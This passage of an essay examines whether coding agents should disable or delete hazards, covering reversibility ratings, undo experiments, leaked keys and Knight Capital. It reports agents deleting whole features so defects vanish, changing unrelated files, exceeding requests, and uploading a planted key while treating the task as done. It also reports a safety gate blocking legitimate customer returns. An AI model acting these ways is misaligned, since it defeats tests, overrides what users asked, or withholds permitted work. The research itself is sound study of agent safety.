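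Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes to see how much this matters. The result differed from their draft ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, or 24.5%. The translation was more cautious for 85 of those tools and less cautious for 33. Some of the differences were unavoidable, because no combination of labels translates into "compensable". For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent asks before acting. If it used the labels instead of the draft ratings, it would start asking for 41 of them and stop asking for 20.

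The extra questions were concentrated among tools with a draft rating of restorable. The labels would make the agent ask about 19 of the 28 such tools the study compared. At face value, this suggests that agents using the labels ask too often about changes they could undo themselves.

But "restorable" is also the least certain of the draft ratings. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with the help of an AI system and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the draft for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. He kept the "restorable" rating for only one of the 31 tools that had it in the draft. If he was right about the rest, most of the labels' extra questions were justified.

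Sufi's review can't settle the matter, because he co-authored the study and approved the AI system's proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. At least one proposal was wrong. It treated a browser tool as having no effect, although the tool can write its output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't present the match rate as a measure of accuracy or as evidence against the classes. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. A model prompted only to prefer reversible actions has to make assumptions about both without a written definition, and it is unlikely to be more consistent.

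The classes did not reduce the number of approval requests either. Waghmare and Sufi applied them, along with a rule against sending data out after the agent had read some, to recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on two sets of test tasks. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, this policy would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a cruder policy based on whether a tool reads or writes. It did catch more attacks in which text planted by an outsider had misled the agent. Of the 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, it caught all 29, while the cruder policy caught 18. All 11 extra catches depended on treating fetching a web page as a possible leak, so they are evidence for tracking where data goes more than for rating reversibility.

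### Undoing that loses work

The recovery experiments are more informative than the ratings because Waghmare and Sufi ran the undo and checked the result. In one set, they saved a copy of a file, made an agent's edit, and in some cases added a later edit by someone else. They then tried to remove the agent's edit in three ways, including a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file and is meant to remove only the agent's changes. Each result was the same for all four test files.

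| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | Original returns | Original returns; later work lost | Original returns; later work lost |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Original returns | File left as it is | File left as it is |
| Three-way merge | Original returns | Agent's edit removed; later work kept | File left as it is |

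Restoring the whole copy brought back the exact state before the agent's edit, but it also erased a colleague's work. The planning definition does not account for this, because it applies the reverse plan directly to the state the agent left. Once somebody else has worked on the file, nobody wants the earlier state anymore. The same thing happened in a database, where dropping a table the agent had created restored the database's original state exactly but also deleted a row someone had since added to the table.

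A Git experiment exposed a different fault in the draft ratings, which call a commit restorable because Git's soft reset command returns the branch to the previous commit without touching the files. This worked for ordinary commits. When a merge of two lines of work was pending, however, the reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not the markers Git keeps until a merge is complete. One of these markers identifies the other line of work. Without it, the next commit would lack its link to that work, and a programmer who checked only the files would not notice the problem.

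Undoing "the last commit" also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent. The command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on disk.

Closing a browser tab can destroy work even when the tab can be reopened. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them with the browser's own command. Unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor disappeared in all three browsers.

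All of these tests used small synthetic examples that Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims. The tests show that the undos can fail, but not how often they fail in real projects. This still supports the study's warning that the existence of an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone.

### Searching for a way back

Waghmare and Sufi's system looks up a rating that someone wrote in advance. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the computer searches for a recovery sequence each time an agent proposes a change, and blocks the change if it finds no good one.

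The search relies on a hand-written list of what can undo each tool's effects. Every step *u* in a recovery sequence π gets a score φ between 0 and 1. For an exact inverse, the score is *w*, the list author's confidence in the entry. An inverse that works only under some condition also scores *w*, provided that the condition currently holds. Compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. Using something up irreversibly, or causing an effect outside the system, scores 0. The whole sequence is only as good as its worst step:

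φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

POLAR blocks any change that scores below 0.80. Compensation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 would score 0.855 and pass, but a sequence with one irreversible step scores 0 regardless of the other steps.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, with the largest gains from weaker models at the airline. At the shop, the score of one stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked that model from processing returns and exchanges, which have effects outside the system. Customers can have good reason to ask for both, and Kang and colleagues consider the blocking a plausible cause of the drop. A similar gate could stop an agent from removing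 a hazard, because it checks whether an action can be undone without considering what the user asked for.

Even at the airline, the search may have contributed little to the gains. Kang and colleagues tested a variant of POLAR that could use only exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so this variant refused nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Kang and colleagues therefore have not shown that the search is better than blanket refusal. POLAR also never runs the recovery sequences it finds, so it could approve an action whose undo would fail, as the soft reset did with the pending merge.

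### Deletion and the debug endpoint

Whether an agent can undo deleting the debug handler depends mostly on whether Git has a copy. Git's *Undoing Things* says that people can almost always recover committed work, but probably can't recover work they lose before committing it. CodeRefinery's *Undoing and recovering* extends the chance of recovery to files that someone has at least staged with `git add`. An untracked file, which nobody has added to Git, has no such protection.

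The table assumes that no other backup exists.

| What the agent does to the handler file | If Git has the latest version | If Git has never tracked the file |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | Restore it from the last commit | Probably gone for good |
| Replaces its contents with a stub that returns "not found" | Restore it from the last commit | Old contents probably gone for good |
| Comments out every line | Delete the comment marks | Delete the comment marks |
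| Renames it | Rename it back | Rename it back |

A file with uncommitted changes falls between the two columns, because Git can restore the last committed version but not the work since then.

Commenting out text is easy to undo, even in an untracked file, because the old text stays in place. Overwriting the old contents with a stub is also an edit, but it loses as much as deleting them would. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, when the system could not save the prior state before an edit, the edit fell back to R4 and the system withheld it.

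Renaming a file can also destroy another one. If the agent uses the Unix command `mv` to rename the handler to `debug.bak` and a file with that name already exists, `mv` normally replaces the existing file. The open-source undo tool doover accordingly has rules for `mv`, `git checkout` and a download command as well as for `rm`, which deletes files.

In some setups, an edit is safer than a deletion. When file checkpointing is on, Anthropic's SDK for building agents backs up a file before its Write or Edit tool changes it. An agent could then overwrite an untracked handler with the Edit tool and get the old contents back. Checkpointing generally doesn't cover shell commands, so the agent could lose the same file by deleting it with `rm` or editing it with `sed`. The Edit tool is safer here because of the backup, which a commit would also provide.

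Deletions and irreversible actions are overlapping but different categories. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) puts deletion in two classes. It lists creating and deleting a file as an example of actions that exactly undo each other, and deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action. A rule that stops an agent at every deletion would still let it take irreversible actions such as sending an email or overwriting somebody's only copy of a file.

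Waghmare and Sufi say that a correct rating of reversibility does not replace an assessment of severity, authorization or limits specific to the field, because even an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm first. If an agent deletes the committed handler for a login page by mistake, one command restores the file, but customers can't log in until someone notices, runs the command and deploys the result. Knowing that the file is easy to restore also doesn't tell the agent whether the user wanted it deleted.

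## When a disabled component remains dangerous

An agent that disables a component instead of deleting it can easily undo the change, but the component may still be dangerous. In most cases, you can tell by checking whether any program or person can still run, read or use it after the fix, either in the live system or from a stored copy. If so, the hazard remains, and the fix has failed or at best contained it.

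An agent that saves the prior state before every deletion will also save hazards that are dangerous to keep, such as passwords. Saving a copy is a sensible precaution when the hazard is code that has to run to cause harm, so the debug handler is safe to keep in Git. But a password is information, and anyone who can read the saved copy can use it.

Most of the cases below come from standard engineering advice about mistakes people make. The Knight Capital trading loss is a documented event from 2012, long before coding agents. The cases involving agents come near the end.

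### Leaked keys

Suppose a programmer commits a source file containing a key, a string of characters that a program uses to prove it has permission to use a service, and pushes the commit to a shared repository. The user asks an agent to fix the leak. Neither commenting out the line nor deleting it would fully fix the leak, because the key stays readable in the earlier commit and the service still accepts it.

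The fix is to make the key useless. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users to start by revoking the key, so that the service rejects it, or rotating it, which means replacing it and retiring the old one. This may be all they need to do, because the old key no longer gives anyone access.

GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked keys, warns in its guide *Leaks remediation* against only committing a corrected version on top of the leak. It also warns against only taking down the repository, because other people's copies (forks) still contain the key. The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, also says in *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* that deleting the whole repository does not fix the problem. GitGuardian says revoking the key takes about three minutes, and advises cleaning the history and inspecting the logs afterward.

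Revoking a key too soon can break a program that still depends on it. When GitHub let users revoke its own access tokens directly from a leak alert, *Secret scanning* (2024) advised them to contact the token's owner first if possible, and to consider rotating the token before reporting it. An agent following this advice would create a new key, give it to every program that needs one, check that they all work and then revoke the old key. It would then try the old key to confirm that the service refuses it, because searching the current files for the key can't show whether it still works.

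Revocation usually can't be undone, and Waghmare and Sufi's policy requires approval for it. That is reasonable, since revoking the wrong key could stop a business from operating, but the agent needs to ask for approval at once and explain that the key still works.

#### Rewriting the history

Git also lets people rewrite a repository's history so that the key no longer appears in any commit, but the service will still accept the key, and others may still be able to find it. GitHub explains that the old commits can survive in colleagues' clones, forks, pull requests and cached pages on GitHub. A colleague with an old clone can bring the key back with an ordinary pull and push. Someone who compares an old clone with the new history can also see what the owner tried to hide.

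Rewriting the Git history can also force the team to discard colleagues' recent work, and GitHub warns that the rewrite becomes irreversible once the user starts pushing the new history to the server. An agent could therefore take a disruptive, irreversible step and still leave the key usable.

Many developers have tried to remove secrets by rewriting a repository's history. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive copies of 111 million public Git repositories in Software Heritage, an archive that keeps old versions even after their owners rewrite them. It found 13 million alterations that removed files with names suggesting secrets, across about 75,000 repositories. The archive still had the removed files. The paper calls removing files from the history "only partial remediation" and says that once the owner has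 rotated the keys, there is arguably little point in rewriting the history.

File names are only a rough guide to what files contain, because a file with "key" in its name may hold nothing secret. But the researchers checked a random sample by hand and found real credentials. They did not test whether the services still accepted those credentials, so the study shows that old secrets remain readable but not how many still work.

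For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. A year earlier, the figure was nearly 70%. For secrets from 2025, GitGuardian reports that 77% are still valid. The company attributes this to fear that rotating secrets will cause an outage. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and its figures don't separate owners who deleted a secret from their code without revoking it from those who never noticed the leak. Still, the figures suggest that leaked secrets often stay valid for years.

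Rewriting the history makes more sense when the secret can't be replaced, such as a list of customers' phone numbers. Removal then means finding every copy. On a company's own GitHub server, an administrator can search for branches, tags, pull requests and forks that still refer to the old commit. The administrator has to remove every one of these references before purging the commit, and can then clear the cache.

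*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) illustrates why the last check is necessary. The study gave coding agents real bugs to fix, so the researchers first removed the known solutions from each repository. Deleting the references was not enough, because anyone with a commit's identifier could still display it with `git show`. The researchers purged the commits, checked that none remained and cancelled the 12 runs that failed the check. In five other runs, an agent used `git show` to read an earlier commit that had changed a file involved in the solution. Those commits were legitimately part of the history, but the runs show that agents do read old versions when they have access to them.

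### Renamed files and disabled accounts

Renaming a script on a web server to disable it can make matters worse by exposing its source code. Many servers use a file's extension to determine how to handle it. When a visitor requests `profile.asp`, the server runs the code and sends back only the resulting page. If someone renames the file `profile.asp.old`, the server may no longer treat it as code and may send visitors the source itself, including any password inside.

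Security testers routinely look for such files. OWASP's *Review Old Backup and Unreferenced Files for Sensitive Information*, part of a widely used guide to testing web applications, lists renamed old versions among the most common finds, along with compressed backups and automatic file-system snapshots. The ZAP scanner's description of the fault uses the `profile.asp.old` example and recommends removing unnecessary files from the server and not editing files there.

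An agent that wants to keep the old version should move it somewhere the web server can't reach, or rely on a commit if the repository is private. If the file contained a password or private key, Tenable's *Backup File* (2017) also advises making sure it has been rotated, because a stranger may already have downloaded the file. To check the result, someone outside the network can request both the original address and the backup name. Requesting only the original address isn't enough, because the server returns "not found" there after a rename even if the backup is still accessible.

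Disabling an account can leave a similar gap. When an employee leaves, an administrator may disable the account so that the login page rejects the password. But the employee may still have tokens, which a service issues after login so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again. Some services check only that a token is genuine and has not expired, not whether the account is still active, so a thirty-day token could keep working for up to a month after the account is disabled. Locking a user's password on a Linux server also does not necessarily stop that user from logging in with an SSH key, a file used instead of a password.

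When an employee leaves, disabling their account may be better than deleting it, because the company can keep the account's files and activity records. To remove the hazard, the administrator has to end the person's access, which also means ending open sessions and revoking tokens, SSH keys and any keys the employee created for other programs. The administrator can test the usual way of disabling accounts by creating a session and a token on a trial account, disabling it and checking whether either still works.

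### Old code behind a flag

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it accidentally reactivated code it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to trading venues until it had filled the original. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a running count of the shares traded to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where another program could still call it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could still run, but it could no longer detect when an order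 was complete.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended to delete Power Peg and put the new code in its place, reusing the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. It began installing the change on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody else reviewed the work. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

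Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When trading began, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and sent millions of smaller orders to fill them, with nothing to make it stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

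Staff then made the problem worse by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Knight could easily restore the earlier state, but that state was dangerous, and further customer orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Power Peg would have failed the test at any time after 2003, because any program that set the right flag could run it. This did no harm for nine years, which probably made the leftover code look safer than it was. To remove it, Knight had to delete the code from all eight servers and confirm it was gone from each before reusing the flag. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the server Knight missed.

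The leftover code was only part of the failure, because Knight also had no automatic limit on its total exposure and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Either safeguard might have made the loss much smaller. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over Knight's inadequate safeguards in its first case under the rule that governs brokers' access to markets.

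### Personal data marked as deleted

Many applications "delete" a customer by marking the record as deleted in the database. The application then hides the record, and staff can restore it if the customer or an employee made a mistake. This protection is useful for a few days or weeks. But anyone who can query the database directly can still read the record, and it may appear in an export or report whose programmer forgot to exclude hidden records.

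When the law requires erasure, hiding the record is not enough. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The organisation may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or to deal with a legal claim, so an agent shouldn't assume that every request requires immediate deletion. If no exception applies, a copy the agent keeps so it can undo the erasure defeats the purpose of the request.

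Removing a record means erasing it from the live database and dealing with its copies in exports, search indexes and other services. Changing one record inside an old backup may be impractical, so a common approach is to let backups expire on a fixed schedule and keep a list of erasures to repeat if anyone restores a backup. Someone should check the erasure by querying the database and the other stores directly, because a search through the application would give the same result whether the record was erased or only hidden.

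### When a soft fix is the right one

#### Quarantined malware

Antivirus programs often quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it. They move the file to a protected folder and usually encode it so that the computer can't run it by accident. These programs sometimes mistake harmless files for malware, and quarantine lets an administrator restore a file the business needs. It also keeps a sample for analysts to study.

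The file passes the test if no ordinary program or user can run it. Even then, the malware may still be running in memory, and a scheduled task may download it again an hour later. An agent checking the fix has to look for both, whether it disabled the file or deleted it.

#### Evidence after an attack

During an incident, deleting too early can leave other hazards in place. Suppose an intruder has taken over a server and copied some of its keys. If an agent wipes the server immediately, it may destroy the logs that show which keys the intruder took, and the company won't know which to revoke.

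The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the need to preserve evidence among the criteria for choosing how to contain an incident. It also lists how long the solution will last, which may range from hours for an emergency workaround to years for a permanent fix. *Remediate leaked secrets*, a guide from HashiCorp, which makes software for storing keys, follows NIST's framework for incidents.

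Responders can disconnect the server from the network, copy its disk and investigate the copy, then wipe and rebuild the original. The copy may contain malware and working passwords, so only the investigators should have access to it, and the team still needs to revoke the passwords. Disconnecting the server is containment in the strict sense, because the team has planned the removal and has a reason to wait.

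#### A service nobody seems to use

Companies often have old services with no known users. An engineer can switch one off for a trial period, keep its data and see whether anyone reports a problem. This would reveal a dependency like the nightly monitoring script in the debug-endpoint example. If someone needs the service, the engineer can switch it back on within minutes.

The trial has to be long enough to include the service's least frequent use. A week could miss a program that runs at the end of each quarter. The engineer should also restart the machine to check that the service stays off, and try to connect to it from outside. A dangerous service will pass the test for as long as it stays off. Someone still needs to be responsible for the decision at the end of the trial, because a service turned off temporarily can stay off for years and then come back on when a colleague restores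 an old configuration.

#### Code that no program can reach

Programmers can switch some features off when they build an application, so that the finished program doesn't contain those features' code. The source is still in the repository, but an attacker who reaches the live application can't run it. Power Peg's code, by contrast, was on the live servers, and a flag could start it at any moment.

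An agent needs evidence before it treats code as unreachable. It can check that the compiled program does not contain the feature and that every server runs that version. Searching the source for calls to a function is weaker evidence, because some programs assemble a function's name at runtime and then call it by that name.

Even code that never runs can do some harm if people or agents copy it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on projects that already contained insecure code. Every leading agent in its experiments carried vulnerabilities from the existing code into new code, and warnings against copying bugs did not fully prevent this. On average, the agents identified the vulnerabilities they had introduced in 69.9% of later reviews. They attributed 76.5% of their vulnerable choices to following the existing code.

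The study was not about disabled code, and an agent might treat a commented-out function as a worse example to follow than one in active use. But if it bases a new page on a commented-out handler that has no login check, and omits the check again, the new page has the same hazard. That is a reason to delete unreachable code eventually, though it is rarely urgent.

### What agents have done

Agents do leave hazards active, but most published examples are incomplete repairs, not cases where an agent disabled something to avoid deleting it. The broadest evidence comes from *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models on ten computers that the researchers had set up and then attacked. Each agent received a read-only copy of the disk, security alerts and scan results, and had to work out what had happened and write a plan for repairing the damage.

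All 23 models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but these averages exclude one of the ten tasks, which it refused. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and planned a fix for every problem on any of the computers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap largely to incomplete fixes and less to wrong actions. The agents often began correctly by proposing to stop a malicious process or remove a file the attacker had left, but then failed to propose rotating the stolen credentials, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the business's own service still worked. This mistake resembles deleting a leaked key from a file without revoking it. A reluctance to delete doesn't explain it, because the agents were willing to delete the visible part of the problem.

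The agents only wrote plans, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if they had carried them out. Three language models graded the plans against checklists written by security experts. All three were also among the models being tested, and one was Claude Opus 4.7. Averaging their grades reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested agents' repairs to applications in which text from a language model can trigger something dangerous, such as a database command. Of the repairs that failed, between 27.1% and 44.4% left the application working normally but still open to attack. These percentages don't give the share of all repairs that were unsafe.

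One of the vulnerabilities was in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat application whose chat window had a protection against harmful web code turned off, so code in a model's reply could reach the user's browser. The agents' patches for such problems tended to be superficial. For example, they filtered web code in one message path, and one of the security tests could still exploit the application. This is the closest of these examples to a soft fix, because the filter leaves the dangerous setting in place. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair vulnerabilities, guards against the similar shortcut of only inserting a check near the crash. It uses tasks in which the crash report alone doesn't reveal the faulty code.

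In an example from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent neither disabled nor removed a hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a code-sharing site. The researchers had planted a key for an outside service in one of the project's files. The agent saw the key and also displayed a separate file of credentials, but it uploaded the project with the planted key still inside. It then checked the list of uploaded files and treated the task as complete. The agent received full marks for the visible task but failed the hidden safety check.

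Nobody had asked that agent to look for leaked keys, so it did not choose a milder fix over removing them. None of these studies includes an agent that commented out, renamed or disabled a hazard because deletion seemed too risky. They do show that a finished task and a passing test are poor evidence that the hazard is gone.

### The cases compared

| Hazard and soft fix | Can anyone still run, read or use it? | What ends the danger | How to check | Basis |
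|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked key, deleted or commented out in the current file | Yes: it is in the history and the service accepts it | Revoke or rotate the key | Confirm that the service refuses the old key | Standard advice, with studies of real repositories |
| Source file renamed on a web server | Often: the server may send its source to visitors | Move the file out of the server's reach; rotate any keys inside | Request the old and new names from outside | Standard advice |
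| Disabled account with working tokens | Yes, until the tokens expire | End sessions; revoke tokens and keys | Try a token from a disabled trial account | Standard advice |
| Old code behind a flag | Yes: another program can set the flag | Delete the code from every server | Inspect each server before reusing the flag | Documented event (Knight Capital) |
| Personal data marked as deleted | Yes, through the database, exports or backups | Erase the data and deal with its copies | Query each store directly | Legal requirement and standard advice |
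| Quarantined malware | No, unless an administrator restores it | Quarantine is enough for the file itself | Look for running processes and scheduled tasks | Standard advice |
| Attacked server, disconnected to preserve evidence | Only investigators, if they control access | Copy the disk, revoke stolen keys, then wipe and rebuild | Confirm that the server is offline and the copy is readable | NIST guidance |
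| Unused service, switched off for a trial | No, while it stays off | Delete the service when the trial ends | Restart the machine and try to connect | Standard advice |
| Feature left out of the finished program | Nobody can run it; people and agents can read the source | Leaving it out is enough for now; delete the source later | Inspect the program on every server | Standard advice |

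## When reversibility is a poor guide to safety

The soft fixes above are nearly all easy to undo, including those that leave the hazard live. An agent therefore can't pick out the safe ones by asking whether it could reverse them. The preference for reversible actions still has a reasonable argument behind it:

1. Agents misjudge what to change often enough to matter.
2. A reversible action limits the cost of such a mistake.
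3. Little harm occurs while the decision waits.
4. Someone will return to finish the job.

An agent that is unsure should therefore take the reversible action and leave the rest for later. Anthropic makes a short version of this argument when it explains that it asks Claude Code to confirm risky actions because a pause does little harm, while an unwanted action can lose work.

The claims about misjudgement and the consequences of mistakes hold up well. The claims about waiting and returning are true of most things an agent might hesitate to delete, such as old branches and promotional emails, but not of a live hazard.

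### How often agents misjudge

PocketOS and the Codex users lost data because agents deleted the wrong things, but those incidents don't show how often agents make that mistake. The available studies don't measure it directly either.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), the closest study, gave agents 25 defective pull requests (proposed changes to a project) to repair. Agents working alone often got rid of the defect by removing the whole feature. The researchers then gave agents feedback from an external checker, with and without a check for deletions. In an analysis that included a build check, the repair rate without the deletion check was 54% for Haiku, 70% for Sonnet and 85% for Fable, all Claude models. Adding the deletion check raised the rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. The share of runs in which the defect disappeared hardly changed, so the check mainly turned removals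 into repairs, a difference that a test for the defect alone would have missed.

Other studies measure how often agents make changes nobody asked for. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. On system tasks, they disturbed the working environment in up to 53% of cases, for example by running `git checkout` or installing packages. These are the highest rates reported, so the rates for a typical agent are lower.

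*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions. In 10.2% of the episodes where an agent's work departed from what the developer wanted, the agent did more than it was asked to do. Some agents, for example, treated a question about the code as permission to change it. The 10.2% is a share of the episodes that went wrong, so the share of all sessions could be much smaller, or about as large if most sessions went wrong.

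Newer models may be less prone to destructive mistakes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. If that improvement continues, there will be less reason for caution, but a precaution can still be justified when even a rare mistake could wipe a production database.

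### What a reversible action protects against

Reversibility helps when an agent changes something it should have left alone. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, developers took over from the agent in 13.33% of the episodes in which it exceeded the request, the highest rate for any type of failure. The study suggests they probably did so because clicking "undo" is easier than describing a rollback to the agent.

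Losses are worse when nobody can undo the change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and found that the harm was often permanent. Deletions made up 39%, leaks of secrets 17%, and writes 44%, including replacing source files with placeholder stubs and cutting files to zero bytes. A collection of reports can't show how common any of these are, but it supports preferring reversible actions over a rule aimed only at deletion, because that rule would miss the writes, which were the largest group.

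An agent can also easily satisfy a rule aimed at deletion without preserving anything. In one run in *Fixed or Deleted?*, the agent emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the deletion check did not cover.

A reversible action can still allow irreversible harm if it leaves in place something the agent should have removed. Suppose the agent comments out the debug page's route, but another route leads to the same handler. The agent can restore the commented line later, but if a stranger has used the other route to read customer records, nobody can undo that disclosure.

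Waghmare and Sufi say that a backup can't undo a disclosure. They also define their classes for a call that succeeds as requested. The rating covers what an edit changes, so an agent's one-line edit to the route gets the same rating whether or not it closes the page.

### The value of keeping options open

The best theoretical support for the cautious rule comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knows what it will be worth undeveloped. An owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later, but development can't be undone.

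Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Let *B*₁(0) be the benefit of preserving the land in the first period. Let *B*₂(0, θ) and *B*₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefits of preserving and developing it, where θ is something the owner learns only when the second period begins. An owner who preserves now and decides later, knowing θ, expects:

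*V* = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

An owner who also preserves now, but settles the second-period choice in advance using averages, expects:

*V*\* = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

The *option value* is the difference, *V* − *V*\*. It can't be negative, because an owner who learns θ can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it. It is positive when learning θ would change the choice. A standard comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out the option value, and so favours irreversible development too much.

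Deleting the only copy of a file is like developing the land. If the agent keeps the file and later learns that a colleague needs it, the colleague still has it. Keeping the file has this advantage even if neither the agent nor its user is averse to risk.

But the advantage comes from what the agent learns. Fisher says that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker is assumed to learn by waiting. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* warns that delay gains nothing if the decision-maker's ignorance can't be resolved. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that in the case Arrow and Fisher studied, the information arrives with time, whatever the owner decides.

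Delaying a removal usually doesn't tell a coding agent whether the removal is safe. Suppose the agent wants to remove a debug page that a monitoring script might fetch. Somebody already knows whether the script does, and the agent can find out only by asking or by taking the page offline and seeing whether anyone complains. If it comments out the route, reports success and ends the session, it has delayed the removal without arranging to learn anything. Someone may still complain, but they would also have complained if the agent had deleted the file.

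An agent can also keep the option of undoing a deletion by saving a copy first. The argument for keeping that option therefore supports copying the hazard and then deleting it at least as well as it supports only disabling it. It supports disabling more strongly when the agent can't make a copy, or when the copy would itself be dangerous, as with a password.

### Harm during the wait

In the model, preserved land does no damage while its owner decides what to do with it. Climate change is a closer comparison for a live hazard, because warming continues while governments wait for better evidence. The OECD describes both the money spent on action and the warming itself as irreversible.

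Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait before acting, whereas permanent damage is a reason to act early, even when a conventional cost-benefit calculation comes out against it. When both are present, greater uncertainty can favour either choice. Pindyck cites a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent and the cost of reducing it is at least partly unrecoverable. In that model, uncertainty could either raise or lower the best initial level of emissions.

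In one version of Pindyck's model, the cost of pollution has to reach a threshold before action is worthwhile. More uncertainty about future costs raises the threshold, which matches the logic of the cautious rule. But the threshold is also proportional to the unrecoverable cost of acting, so when that cost is near zero, there is almost no reason to wait. Deleting a handler that Git can restore is close to that case, while the disclosure of customer records is permanent. The comparison is imperfect because pollution accumulates gradually, whereas a stranger finding the page is a single event that may or may not happen.

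#### Whether anyone comes back

A short delay in removing even a dangerous page may be acceptable, so much depends on whether someone returns to finish the removal. The user has no reason to come back unless the agent mentions the leftover handler in its closing message or records the remaining work where people will look. A soft fix may even make the user less likely to return, because it can stop the alert that drew attention to the problem.

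People don't reliably come back to finish the job either. GitGuardian found that most of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in 2026, and Knight Capital left Power Peg on its servers for nine years. A warning doesn't always make an agent finish the job. In nine runs in *Fixed or Deleted?*, the agent had feedback from the checker, but the feature was still missing at the end. The checker had reported the deletion in six of those runs. This is only indirect evidence about soft fixes, because those agents needed to restore something rather than remove it.

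### Relative reachability

Years before coding agents became common, researchers tried to build similar caution into an agent's reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted agents to avoid unnecessary disruption without anyone listing every possible disruption in advance. They accepted that a task can require removal, and one of their examples is an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily.

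Their agent receives the reward for its task minus a penalty for its impact:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, and *d* measures how far the resulting state departs from a baseline state, *s*′. β sets the weight of the penalty for that departure.

To measure the departure, Krakovna and colleagues look at what the agent could still bring about. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *y* in any number of steps and 0 if it can't. If *S* is the set of all possible states and |*S*| is their number, *relative reachability* is:

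*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1 / |*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0), over all states *s* in *S*

Relative reachability compares how reachable each state is from the baseline with how reachable it is now, counts only the losses, and averages them over all states. A simpler penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so the agent is penalized as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability improves on this because it rises with the number of states the agent can no longer reach.

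#### The penalty for leaving a hazard alone

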